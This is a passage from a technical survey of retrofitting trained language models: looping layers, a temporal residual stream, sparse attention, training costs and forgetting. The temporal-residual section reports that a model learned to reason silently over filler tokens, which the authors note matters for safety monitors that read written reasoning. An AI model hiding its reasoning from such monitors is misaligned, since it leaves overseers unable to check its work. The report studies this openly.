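More importantly, the looped models outperformed the original model given ordinary continued training in mathematics. After training on about 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, they were more accurate on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, even when both kinds of model had used the same amount of training computation. Training on mathematics alone slightly lowered scores on tests of common sense and general science, so the team tried a mixture of web text, general instruction data and mathematics. Some runs began with a "healing" phase on web text only. The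 table shows the results for TinyLlama, with the looped versions running 32 loops. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

| Model | Training text | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 26 billion tokens of the mixture | 52.0 | 14.5 | 39.4 | 32.7 |
| Looped | 26 billion of web text, then the mixture | 51.2 | 14.2 | 44.8 | 37.7 |
| Original | 26 billion tokens of the mixture | 46.2 | 14.4 | 45.1 | 35.2 |
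| Original | 26 billion of web text, then the mixture | 45.2 | 12.8 | 44.4 | 36.5 |

Without the healing phase, the looped model scored almost six points below the original on MMLU. Adding the phase nearly closed the gap. The healing phase doubles the amount of training text, but the original model hardly changed when it was trained on the same extra text, so the looped model was probably recovering from the loss of its layers.

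The gain is five or six points on GSM8K, but there is no gain on MATH over the better of the two ordinary runs. The GSM8K gain depends on running many loops, since the healed model scores only 26.5% with one loop. McLeish and colleagues did not test larger models, and they list automatic control of the number of loops as future work.

### A loop that starts as the original model

A looped model can keep all the original model's layers and reproduce its output exactly when it runs one loop. Shapiro's *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* does this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions. The first six of its 24 layers form the prelude, the next 12 form the looped block and the last six form the coda.

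The block starts from the prelude's output instead of noise, so one loop runs every layer once in the original order. A new component, the bridge, acts only when the state goes back for another loop. Leaving out a normalisation step, it computes

$$u_t = h_t + g\,(W_p\,p + W_s\,h_t - h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the block's output after loop $t$, $p$ is the prelude's output, $g$ is a trainable gate, and $W_p$ and $W_s$ are trainable matrices. The result $u_t$ is the block's next input. Feeding $p$ back in keeps each loop tied to the original text. Shapiro reports that without it, repeated application soon pushes the stream into states the pretrained layers never handled.

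A single loop never uses the bridge, so training the bridge cannot change the one-loop output, but training the block can. Shapiro therefore tested the one-loop model on two ARC science benchmarks, and it stayed within his preset margin of three points. Extra loops reduced accuracy on such questions. In one diagnostic on an earlier version, correct answers fell from 155 with one loop to 71 with eight.

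The model is trained to follow a chain. Given a scrambled list of statements such as "Ben passes to Max", "Max passes to Eve" and "Eve passes to Kai", it has to say who comes three steps after Ben. Shapiro first graded the state after every loop, which should be Max after the first, Eve after the second and Kai after the third. He then graded only final answers for 1,000 training steps, after which 625 of 640 intermediate states were still correct. When he ran more loops than a question required, 357 of 384 extra states contained the next name in the chain. The block had evidently learned to move one step along the chain per loop.

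He trained two versions. The first updates the whole block and the bridge, about 180 million parameters. The second freezes the original weights and trains the bridge and a rank-16 LoRA, about 6 million parameters. On 1,792 questions with chains of 1 to 14 steps, the first version got 84.0% right and the second got 83.8%. Training had covered chains of up to eight steps. The second version was slightly better up to 11 steps, and the first was clearly better from 12 to 14.

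A model of the same size that Shapiro fine-tuned to write out its steps scored 72.1%. It was nearly perfect on chains of up to ten steps but got only 2.5% right on chains of 11 to 14 steps, where the 180-million-parameter looped model got 53.1%. The two models had different training histories, so looping may not explain the whole difference. The looped model also needed someone to set the right number of loops. When Shapiro trained a small component to choose the number, it was right on only 70 of 768 questions, even though each question stated the number of steps.

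Shapiro tried and failed to add a second skill, following the chain backwards, which matters to anyone planning several retrofits in a row. The model could learn this skill on its own, with 63 of 64 answers correct, when the prompt spelled out the reversed list. But no training run that continued from the already trained model learned it while keeping both the first mechanism and general ability.

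The larger version came closest. With examples of the old task mixed in, it answered all 64 inverse questions correctly and kept the old skill on symbolic questions, but its accuracy on the same chains written as ordinary sentences fell by 5.9 points, almost twice the allowed drop. After 100 steps, the 6-million-parameter version answered only 2 of the 64 inverse questions correctly, and its accuracy on the weakest group of old questions had fallen to 9%. Freezing the original weights protected the original model, but the old and new skills had to share the same small adapter. Shapiro proposes a separate adapter for each skill but has not tested this.

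All this comes from one author, one half-billion-parameter model and artificial tasks, and a larger model might have room for both skills. Shapiro also met a training problem that probably applies more widely. New weights often need larger steps than old ones, so Shapiro first scaled up the gradients for part of a matrix. This failed without any error message, because Adam, a common optimiser, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a gradient ten times larger produces almost the same step. Shapiro fixed the problem by storing the new weights as a separate matrix with its own learning rate.

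### Carrying a state from one token to the next

Looping adds depth within each token, but a model can also pass the results of its deep layers forward to the next token. In an ordinary transformer, a layer attending to earlier tokens can use only what the layers below it have computed for them. The final state of one token therefore reaches the early layers of the next only through the single word the model outputs.

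Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, carry that state in a second residual stream, $B$, alongside the usual one, $A$. Each sublayer $f$ (an attention part or an MLP) now takes a mixture of the two streams as its input. Its output $y$ updates $A$ to $A'$ and, scaled by $s_B$, updates $B$ to $B'$:

$$y = f(r_A A + r_B B), \qquad A' = A + y, \qquad B' = B + s_B\,y$$

The final state of $B$ at one token becomes its starting state at the next:

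$$B_0(t) = \phi\big(B_L(t-1)\big), \qquad B_0(1) = 0$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $\phi$ rescales the vector to roughly the size of a token embedding, the vector that normally enters the first layer. Only $A$ goes to the final step that predicts the next token.

Initially, $r_A = 1$, $r_B = 0$ and $s_B = 1$. Every sublayer writes to $B$ but none reads it, so the model computes exactly what it did before. As in block expansion, the parameter set to zero can still learn, because the sublayers already write to $B$, which gives $r_B$ a gradient from the start.

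This adds only 2,752 parameters to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the 4.2-billion-parameter model that Cai and colleagues used. The model has 32 layers with two sublayers each. Three parameters for each of the 64 sublayers make 192, and $\phi$ has another 2,560, one for each entry in the stream.

They trained this model and an unmodified copy on the same 3 billion tokens of general and mathematical text, then on the same 2 billion tokens of worked reasoning. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 100 competition mathematics problems. The retrofit raised accuracy from 62.6% to 69.9% on AIME 2024, from 47.7% to 60.3% on AIME 2025 and from 87.0% to 91.8% on AMC 2023. Its solutions were also 9% to 16% shorter. On five broader benchmarks the gain was 1.5 points.

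Fine-tuning a retrofitted model takes about 2.9 times as much computation per token as ordinary training, so comparing models at equal data favors the retrofit. Even so, a retrofit that Cai and colleagues fine-tuned on 0.5 billion tokens used less computation than the unmodified model fine-tuned on 2 billion, and scored 3.6 points higher on the competition problems. On the broader benchmarks, the retrofit's advantage disappeared at equal computation.

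Earlier designs also feed a state back, but they add it to the stream that already carries the token. Cai and colleagues retrofitted several of them onto the same model and compared the improvement in validation loss, the prediction error on held-out text. Recycler, from ByteDance, achieved about a fifth of the new design's improvement, and T²MLR, an earlier design by Cai's own group, achieved less than 40%. The Full-Bandwidth Transformer did slightly worse than the unmodified model. All three were meant mainly for pretraining, where a model can form its representations around the feedback, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well they work in pretraining.

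In the ablations, a second stream that was not carried between tokens gave no improvement, and a state carried into the existing stream gave a fifth of the full design's gain. The separate stream seems to help because the first layers of a trained model normally receive a clean token embedding, and an added state interferes with it. A separate stream also allows each sublayer to have its own reading weight. After training, these weights were largest in the middle of the network, and the top third of the layers wrote almost nothing to $B$.

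A model with a carried state can learn to reason without writing its reasoning down. Cai and colleagues trained one version with meaningless filler tokens in place of part of the written reasoning. On GSM8K, it got about 21% right when it had to answer immediately and 40% after 1,024 fillers. Setting the carried state to zero at the fillers removed the gain, and an unmodified model with the same training gained nothing from them. Cai and colleagues point out that this matters for safety methods that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

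The retrofit is also hard to remove. Removing the carried state from a fine-tuned model cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70% to zero. The retrofit adds very few parameters, but the original weights had changed during fine-tuning to depend on them.

### When a model computes differently in training and in use

The second stream makes training harder because the first layer at token 1,000 depends on the last layer's result at token 999, which depends on the result at token 998, and so on. Computing this exactly would require processing the text one token at a time, whereas transformers normally train on all the tokens of a text at once.

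Cai and colleagues approximate the chain with several parallel passes over the whole text. The first pass uses an empty carried state, and each later pass uses the states from the previous pass, shifted by one token. After $K$ passes the result is exact for the first $K$ tokens and approximate for the rest. Two passes move a state forward by only one token, whereas the exact chain, which the model runs when it writes an answer, may carry a state through thousands of tokens.

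Choosing a training recipe by its validation loss, as developers usually do, would have led to the wrong choice here. The table shows three of the eight runs, with their accuracy on the competition problems, where the unmodified model scored 67.9%.

| Passes in training | Passes with gradients | Lowest validation loss | Loss with eight passes | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5569 | 0.5767 | 67.7% |
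| 6 | 6 | 0.5577 | 0.5617 | 71.6% |
| 6 | Last 2 | 0.5587 | 0.5588 | 76.1% |

The two-pass model had the lowest loss but showed no gain in real use. It had learned to predict well from a state that had moved one token, and its loss rose as more passes brought the computation closer to real use. Across the eight runs, the loss at eight passes predicted accuracy well (a correlation of −0.91 between loss and accuracy), but a lower minimum loss went with lower accuracy (0.89). Sending gradients through only the last two of six passes made the loss almost the same from three passes to eight. Cai and colleagues suggest that this trains each pass to improve whatever state it receives, instead of training all six to work together as a fixed set.

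The same mismatch was destructive in reinforcement learning. The model generates solutions with the exact chain, and the trainer then calculates each generated token's probability in order to raise or lower it. In one run the trainer calculated these probabilities with three parallel passes, so it adjusted a slightly different model from the one that had generated the solutions. Accuracy improved for 100 steps, then fell from 76% to 13% within the next 50, and solutions shrank from over 10,000 tokens to about 1,000.

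The remedy was replay, in which the program stores the carried state of every token as the model generates it, then feeds those states back in during training so that both computations match. With replay, accuracy was still rising after 200 steps. This method is different from the replay of general text that Zhang and colleagues tested. The match is exact only if the model has not been updated since it generated the solutions, so it is not exact in faster training systems that generate and train at the same time.

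Models without recurrence can have a milder form of this problem. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report, describes it in a mixture-of-experts model. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts, so training updates experts that did not produce the answer. DeepSeek records which experts ran and makes the trainer use the same ones, which it found crucial for stable reinforcement learning.

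### Sparse attention in a production model

DeepSeek-V3.2 is also the largest conversion of the kind discussed here, and DeepSeek sells access to it. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier tokens, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek Sparse Attention lets each token attend to only 2,048 earlier ones, or about 1.6% of the total at the end of a 128,000-token text.

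A small new component, the lightning indexer, chooses the tokens. For the current token $t$ and each earlier token $s$, it computes a score

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

where $j$ runs over the indexer's few heads. The vectors $q$ and $k$ are small queries and keys of its own, $w$ weights the heads, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The 2,048 tokens with the highest scores go to the main attention, which works as before on this shorter list. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but each comparison is much cheaper.

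An untrained indexer would choose tokens more or less at random and cut the model off from the text it needs. DeepSeek therefore trained it first, with full attention still running and all other weights frozen. The target is the model's own attention. Suppose there are three earlier tokens and two attention heads, which give them weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Adding these and rescaling the sum to one gives the target $p_t = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$. Training minimises the KL divergence between this target and the indexer's scores:

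$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \text{softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

If the indexer matched the target and could keep two of the three tokens, it would keep the first two, which hold 90% of the attention. This stage took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.

DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained all the weights on another 943.7 billion tokens, at less than a hundredth of the earlier learning rate. The main model learned only from predicting the next token, and the indexer learned only from the KL term. In this stage the KL term covered only the tokens the indexer had selected, so the loss did not directly penalise the indexer for leaving out an important token. The first stage therefore had to teach it roughly which tokens matter.

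*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), from another Chinese developer, tests the warm-up more directly by comparing pretraining runs with and without a short period of full attention at the start. The run with the warm-up did better on short texts and at finding information in long ones. This is partly because attention patterns change quickly early in pretraining, which should be less of a problem in a finished model. MiniMax also uses the warm-up when converting trained models, where the need to train the new indexer is enough to justify it.

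DeepSeek released the first version as V3.2-Exp and compared it with V3.1-Terminus, its predecessor with full attention. The technical report describes their performance as similar. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that scores rose from 88.4% to 89.3% on AIME 2025 and from 38.5% to 40.1% on BrowseComp (a test of finding information on the web), while the Codeforces programming rating rose from 2,046 to 2,121. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 80.7% to 79.9%. The article also reports that processing at a context length of 128,000 tokens costs about \$0.30 per million tokens, down from \$2.30.

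Outside evaluations on long texts are somewhat better evidence, because sparse attention ought to do the most harm there. According to the technical report, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than its predecessor on AA-LCR, a long-context reasoning test, and did better on Fiction.liveBench, a test made up of questions about long stories.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the change in attention. DeepSeek converted a base checkpoint and then ran the later training stages on it, using the same strategy as for the predecessor. The scores therefore show that a sparse model can match a dense one after all that training, but not how much of a finished assistant's behaviour would remain after the conversion alone. A dense model trained on the same extra 944 billion tokens might also have scored a little higher than V3.1-Terminus.

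*IndexCache* (2026) notes that the indexer runs in every layer and that its computation still grows with the square of the text length, so it takes up a significant share of the total computation in very long texts. *IndexCache* reuses one indexer's choices across neighbouring layers. *LatentIndex* (2026) also shares work across layers but lets each layer make its own selection. It uses DeepSeek's two stages to convert the 27-layer DeepSeek-V2-Lite in groups of three layers, with each layer's own full attention as the target for its selection.

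### What successful conversions share

The success of the conversions above depends a good deal on whether the new architecture can compute what the old one did. Shapiro's loop and the temporal residual contain the original model as a special case, so they can start from it with no loss. Sparse attention matches the original on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, because the indexer selects every token. On longer texts it comes close if most of the attention falls on a few tokens. The looped TinyLlama had lost six layers and had no setting that reproduced the original, so it needed billions of tokens of healing. A mechanism that compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size state would have a similar difficulty, since full attention can look up any earlier token directly. Minixhofer, a doctoral student at Cambridge, published an essay on the ingredients of successful retrofitting in January 2026.

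Changing one thing at a time also seems to help. McLeish and colleagues got better general scores when they first trained the looped model on ordinary web text, so that it adapted to its new architecture, and then trained it on new material. DeepSeek trained the indexer before the model used its output. Evidence for gradual change in general is patchier. Changing the number of loops gradually mostly saved computation, and Cai and colleagues don't report a run in which the reading weights start at nonzero values.

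A developer can also use self-distillation, which runs the original and converted models on the same text and trains the converted one to match the original's next-token probabilities, usually by minimising the KL divergence. This corrects the converted model only where it disagrees with the original, so training repairs the damage from the conversion. By contrast, if the original gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the text continues with the third, ordinary training pushes the model towards the third token even if the conversion did no damage. DeepSeek's warm-up applies the same idea inside each layer, with attention weights in place of next-token probabilities.

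A teacher is not always necessary, and neither McLeish and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues used one. Both groups wanted a model that was better at mathematics than the original, and training it to match the original would have penalised every improved answer. Distillation is best suited to making the same model cheaper to run. Even then, DeepSeek used it only for the indexer and trained the rest of the model by having it predict text.

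## What does a retrofit cost?

A developer pays for a retrofit once in training, and often again with every token the model generates afterwards. Researchers usually measure training cost in floating-point operations (single multiplications or additions), because that number doesn't depend on hardware prices. The standard estimate for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

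The factor of 6 is the number of operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, a layer computes $y = Wx$, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. In the backward pass, the layer receives $g$, the gradient of the error with respect to $y$. It computes $W^{\top}g$ to pass the gradient to the layer below and $g\,x^{\top}$ to find how its own weights should change, and each product takes two operations per weight. *KITE* (2026), a paper on expanding trained models, also counts training as three times the computation of a forward pass. The factor of 6 leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which add little unless the texts are long.

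### Why freezing saves less than it seems to

Freezing a layer removes only the last product, $g\,x^{\top}$. The layer still runs forward. If there is a new block anywhere below it, the layer must also pass the gradient down, because otherwise the new block would have nothing to learn from. Only the layers below the lowest new block can skip the backward pass. The estimate becomes

$$C \approx 2D\,(N + N_{\text{up}} + N_{\text{new}})$$

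where $N_{\text{up}}$ counts the parameters from the lowest new block to the top of the model, and $N_{\text{new}}$ counts the parameters in training.

LLaMA Pro is a convenient example. Wu and colleagues added eight blocks to LLaMA2-7B, one after every fourth block, so the lowest new block is the fifth of 40 and the gradient passes through 36 of them. The enlarged model has 8.3 billion parameters and the original 6.7 billion, which leaves 1.6 billion for the new blocks. With 80 billion training tokens, the costs are:

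| Part of the computation | Parameters involved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 8.3 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| Passing gradients down | 7.5 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Gradients for the new weights | 1.6 billion | 0.3 × 10²¹ |
| Total | | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

Training all 8.3 billion parameters would have taken 4.0 × 10²¹ operations, so freezing four fifths of the weights saved only about 30% of the computation. Freezing saves more memory than computation, because an optimiser such as Adam keeps two extra numbers for every weight it trains. Applying the factor of 6 to the new parameters alone would give 0.8 × 10²¹, less than a third of the real figure.

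Even so, the retrofit took only about 3.5% as much computation as pretraining LLaMA2-7B. Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens took about 6 × 6.7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8 × 10²², operations. Wu and colleagues report roughly 2,830 H800 processor-hours for the retrofit, which works out to 275 trillion operations per second for each processor. That is a little over a quarter of the chip's rated peak, which is plausible for a training run. At the \$2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for the similar H100, the retrofit would cost about \$5,700.

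The amount of compute also depends on where the new blocks go. With all eight at the top, the gradient would stop after eight blocks and the total would fall to about 1.8 × 10²¹, but in the law experiment the model also learned much less with the blocks in this position. Self-distillation takes more compute because the original model also has to run forward on every training token. This adds a third if the developer trains all the weights of a model about the same size as the original.

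### Cost per token, in training and in use

The table compares five retrofits. A training value of 1 is the compute needed to train all the original model's weights on one token. The entries for block expansion, OT-DUS and the looped TinyLlama are estimates from layer and parameter counts. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* gives the formula for the second loop, and Cai and colleagues measured the temporal residual's speed.

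| Retrofit | Parameters added | Tokens trained | Cost per training token | In use, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block expansion, LLaMA2-7B | 1.6 billion | 80 billion | About 0.9 | 25% more layers |
| OT-DUS, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5 billion | 1.5 billion | About 0.9 | 50% more layers |
| Looped TinyLlama | Removes about 27% | 26 to 52 billion | About 6 at an average of 32 loops | 1.8 times the layers at 4 loops, 12 times at 32 |
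| Half the layers looped $T$ times, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.6 million, or 6 million with LoRA | Short synthetic tasks | $(1+T)/2$ per forward pass | 2.5 times the computation at $T=4$, 6.5 times at $T=12$ |
| Temporal residual, Qwen3.5-4B | 2,752 | 5 billion | About 2.9 in fine-tuning | 66% to 86% of the generation speed |

The number of added parameters is a poor guide to how much compute a retrofit needs. The temporal residual adds the fewest parameters but nearly triples the compute per fine-tuning token, because each token takes six forward passes and two backward passes. A backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so each token needs ten units of compute instead of the three in ordinary training, or 3.3 times as much. Cai and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.9 on eight processors, which is fairly close to this estimate.

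Time per token is also a poor guide to time per answer. The temporal residual runs at 66% of the original model's speed with 64 requests at once and at 86% with 512. Its solutions are 9% to 16% shorter, so each takes anywhere from slightly less time than before to about 40% more. The looped Qwen model does much more work per token, but it answered the chain questions 7.6 times faster than the model that wrote out its steps, because it wrote far fewer tokens. This advantage depends on the task, since the extra loops only add work on questions that need no stepwise reasoning.

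DeepSeek's sparse attention is the only conversion so far in this report meant mainly to make the model cheaper to run. DeepSeek trained it on 946 billion tokens, an expense that makes sense only for a company that expects to process a great deal of long text.

### Costs that rarely appear in the total

Published compute figures usually cover only the run that worked. Cai and colleagues disclose more than most, listing 19 fine-tuning runs that compare recipes for the temporal residual. Based on the approximate training speeds in that list, the 19 runs took about 2,500 processor-hours, or about twelve times the roughly 200 taken by the run selected for the main results. The 2,500 hours exclude tests of other designs and a reinforcement-learning run that collapsed. Shapiro likewise used compute on failed attempts to teach his looped model a second skill, and on the benchmark tests he had to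 repeat after each one.

A changed architecture also needs new software. The team had to write its own extension to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and check it against a slow reference version. The extension has to process even the prompt one token at a time, so a service with long prompts and short answers would probably lose more speed than the table suggests. For some evaluations, the researchers processed the prompt in three parallel passes instead. Block expansion needs no new software, since existing programs can run a 40-layer LLaMA as easily as a 32-layer one.

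Preference tuning can cost more than the retrofit. A developer who converts a base model, as DeepSeek did, has to run all the later training stages afterwards. A developer who converts an assistant has to repeat those stages if the conversion damages its tuning, unless the developer can transplant the old tuning as a difference in weights. For Olmo 3, the stages after the base model took about nine days on 1,024 processors. That is some 220,000 processor-hours, or \$440,000, and 78 times what LLaMA Pro's retrofit used. Olmo 3 Think is about four times larger than LLaMA Pro and went through long reasoning training, so the ratio for an 8-billion-parameter model might be closer to 20.

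The cost of safety evaluation is harder to estimate, and papers on retrofits generally leave it out. Evaluation needs little computation. The 1,600 competition solutions that Cai and colleagues graded for a model come to about 20 million tokens, which took roughly a thousandth of the computation used in the fine-tuning run. Most of the expense is for skilled people to write adversarial prompts, read the answers and decide whether the results for the old model still apply. A retrofit that makes hidden reasoning possible, as the temporal residual does, adds to this work.

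### Growing a model on purpose

A lab that trains a model from the beginning can plan to grow it along the way, and the evidence for savings is strongest here. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, trained a model with no transformer layers, or just one, for 80% of the training steps and then expanded it to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters. If $\tau$ is the fraction of steps before the expansion, the cost is

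$$C \approx 6D\,\big(\tau N_{\text{small}} + (1-\tau)N_{\text{large}}\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.8$ and a small model of 0.15 billion parameters, training costs about 22% as much as training the large model throughout. The final validation loss was within 0.2% of the loss from training the large model throughout.

The expansion changes the model's function, so the loss jumps when the new layers go in and then recovers. This is harmless in the middle of training. Bu argues that zeroing part of the new layers, the standard method for finished models, can even slow learning afterwards. The grown model caught up reliably only if the expansion came well before the learning rate was lowered, which developers usually do towards the end of training, so a finished model is normally past this point.

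*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller savings from a more careful comparison, in which the researchers tuned a separate recipe for each architecture and budget. Their models get deeper during training by running a middle group of layers more times, with new weights for each added pass. At 10²⁰ operations, an ordinary transformer needed 1.55 times as much computation to reach the same loss. The ratio rose to 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, and the researchers project 2.7 at 10²⁵, a budget thousands of times larger than any they tested.

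Growth accounts for only part of this. The grown models also normalise the residual stream between groups of layers and add back the output of the early layers, which alone gave a factor of 1.25 at the smaller budget. The paper also claims that a grown 7.4-billion-parameter model matches GPT-3 13B with about a twentieth of the computation, but most of that reduction reflects general progress since GPT-3. Compared with a current transformer, the reduction is a factor of 1.8.

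In *LOIRE*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) expanded a language model from 28 million to 105 million parameters in four steps, while adding news, product reviews, biomedical papers and computer science papers to the original encyclopedia articles and books. They used earlier versions of the model as teachers to limit forgetting. Their method used 29% less computation on average than training a model that had its full size from the start and also retrained on saved text from earlier domains. The grown model was also slightly more accurate, averaging 84.8% on ten tasks against 83.2%.

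Most of that saving came from the first stage, when the model was small and training it took 19% as much computation as the baseline. In the third and fourth stages, it took 77% as much. Han and colleagues also grew a model to 1.1 billion parameters, and it forgot much less than a full-size model. But they describe the full-size model as simply trained from scratch, without the replay that the fairer baseline had, so the larger test gives little evidence of how much computation growth saves.

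All three results include the cost of training the small model, as they should when one lab pays for both models. Bu points out that many earlier papers compared only the grown model's training with training from scratch, which overstates the savings. *KITE* adds the two stages together for the same reason. An outsider who downloads open weights pays nothing for the small model but can't choose how long it was trained.

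### When the head start runs out

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that this matters a good deal. In over 450 runs, they trained small models for various lengths of time and then either enlarged them or trained them further on code or mathematics. The final loss followed

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-(\alpha_2 - \alpha_3 \log D_1)} + E$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the numbers of tokens before and after the change, $E$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and the other letters are positive constants. A longer first stage lowers the loss at the start of the second, but it also shrinks the exponent on $D_2$, so each further token helps less. With an exponent of 0.10, for example, ten times more tokens removes 21% of the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.05, it removes only 11%.

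The effect was stronger for enlarged models than for models that kept their size. It also appeared when Liew and Kato started from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet fallen, so the checkpoint's place in the learning-rate schedule can't fully explain it. They also compared a model grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The grown model was better after a short second stage, but the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it, even though the comparison didn't count the compute used to train the base model.

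Current open models are likely to show this effect because their makers train them for a long time. LLaMA2-7B had about 300 tokens per parameter, while *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites about 20 as the ratio that makes best use of a training budget. However, the experiments cover models of only up to about a billion parameters, and the data became too noisy to test some of the formula's predictions for very long second stages. Bu mentions similar findings from several groups, whose mixture-of-experts models converted from dense ones fell behind models trained from scratch after a few hundred billion tokens. For looped models, McLeish and colleagues extrapolated that the new model would catch up at about 950 billion tokens. These figures don't carry over directly to a large model, but they suggest that a retrofit's advantage can last for hundreds of billions of tokens.

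### Choosing between a retrofit, a new model and a larger one

Training from scratch is not a serious option on a compute budget like LLaMA Pro's. At 20 tokens per parameter, 2.8 × 10²¹ operations would train a new model of about 4.8 billion parameters on 97 billion tokens. That model would be smaller than LLaMA2-7B and trained on a twentieth as much text. A new model becomes the better choice when the planned second stage is a sizeable fraction of a full pretraining run, and a lab with that much money can also plan the growth from the start.

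Ordinary training of the existing model is an alternative to a retrofit. The temporal residual's lead over the unmodified model on competition mathematics shrank from 7.5 points to 4.2 after both had 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues found no lead when the models made several passes through a small fine-tuning set. In that situation, the unmodified model gives the same result for about a third of the training cost and needs no new software.

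Another alternative is to download a larger model, which requires no further training but uses more computation for every token, at about two operations per parameter. If a 13-billion-parameter model did the job as well as the 8.3-billion-parameter LLaMA Pro, it would use 9.4 billion more operations per token. The retrofit took 2.8 × 10²¹ operations, so it would save that many after about 300 billion tokens. The real break-even point is probably lower, because processors usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, but the recipe search and any repeated preference tuning would raise it. A company with millions of users may process 300 billion tokens quickly, but a research group or small firm may never process that many and should probably use the larger model.

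## Do the old capabilities survive continued training?

Most old capabilities can survive continued training, but usually only if the developer takes precautions. In LLaMA Pro's law experiment, the model lost five points on MMLU even though all its original weights were frozen, and a model with nothing frozen can lose far more. The loss depends on the learning rate, the training data and whether the model itself wrote the answers it trains on.

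### Why new training damages old abilities

A language model has no separate weights for arithmetic, French or law. A step of training on new data moves the shared weights by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the error on the new data and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The error on old text then changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}}\cdot g \;+\; \tfrac12\,\eta^2\, g^{T} H g$$

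$g_{\text{old}}$ is the gradient of the old error, and $H$ is the curvature of that error, which measures how sharply it rises as the weights move away from a low point. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the first term is positive and the old ability gets worse. In a finished model, pretraining has already brought the old error near a low point, so $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero and the second term matters more.

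The second term grows with the square of the learning rate. If $g^{T}Hg$ is 4, one step at a rate of 0.01 raises the old error by 0.0002, and one step at 0.1 raises it by 0.02. A lower rate also needs more steps to learn as much, so its overall advantage is less than a hundredfold. Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, often to a tenth of its peak or less. Anyone who continues the training has to choose between that low rate, at which the model learns slowly, and a higher one that disturbs the weights again.

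The third cause is the narrower mix of training data. In pretraining, every batch mixes many kinds of text. If a step on legal documents harms the model's French, $g_{\text{old}}$ for French becomes nonzero, and training on the next French text moves the weights back. Training on legal documents alone removes that correction, so small declines in French accumulate.

### Lost knowledge and lost access to it

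A lower score doesn't always mean that the weights have lost the knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), using invented biographies so that they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 people, with details such as birthday, university and employer, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

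To see whether the old facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from this run, trained each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. The training half didn't contain the tested answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final one. The model had kept nearly all of the facts but had mostly lost the ability to apply them to the questions. This test used a lot of retraining, but in a chat model ten examples were enough to restore lost refusals.

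Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without seeing any old data. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose cities, employers and other details came from two separate sets. They then trained it on new people whose details came only from B's set. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

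The collapse happens because questions about hometowns, for example, are all worded alike, so a gradient step on one new hometown moves the model's internal state for every hometown question in the same direction, towards the cities in B's set. Suppose the right city for someone in group A scores 10, the next-best city in A's set scores 7 and the best city in B's set scores 6. If training adds 5 to every city in B's set, the best of them now scores 11 and the model wrongly picks it, but the right city is still three points ahead of the others in A's set. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline was left.

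They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text, and tracked facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people, accuracy on the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they were about real products, it never recovered. The kind of product hints at the manufacturer (a car model suggests a carmaker), so the shared shift remained useful for predicting the new facts and training didn't undo it. In both cases, removing the single largest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The experiment used one small model, and the two sets of new facts differ in other ways too. But if the result holds more widely, a developer can't tell from a benchmark score alone whether a capability is gone or just temporarily inaccessible.

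### Learning rates and replay

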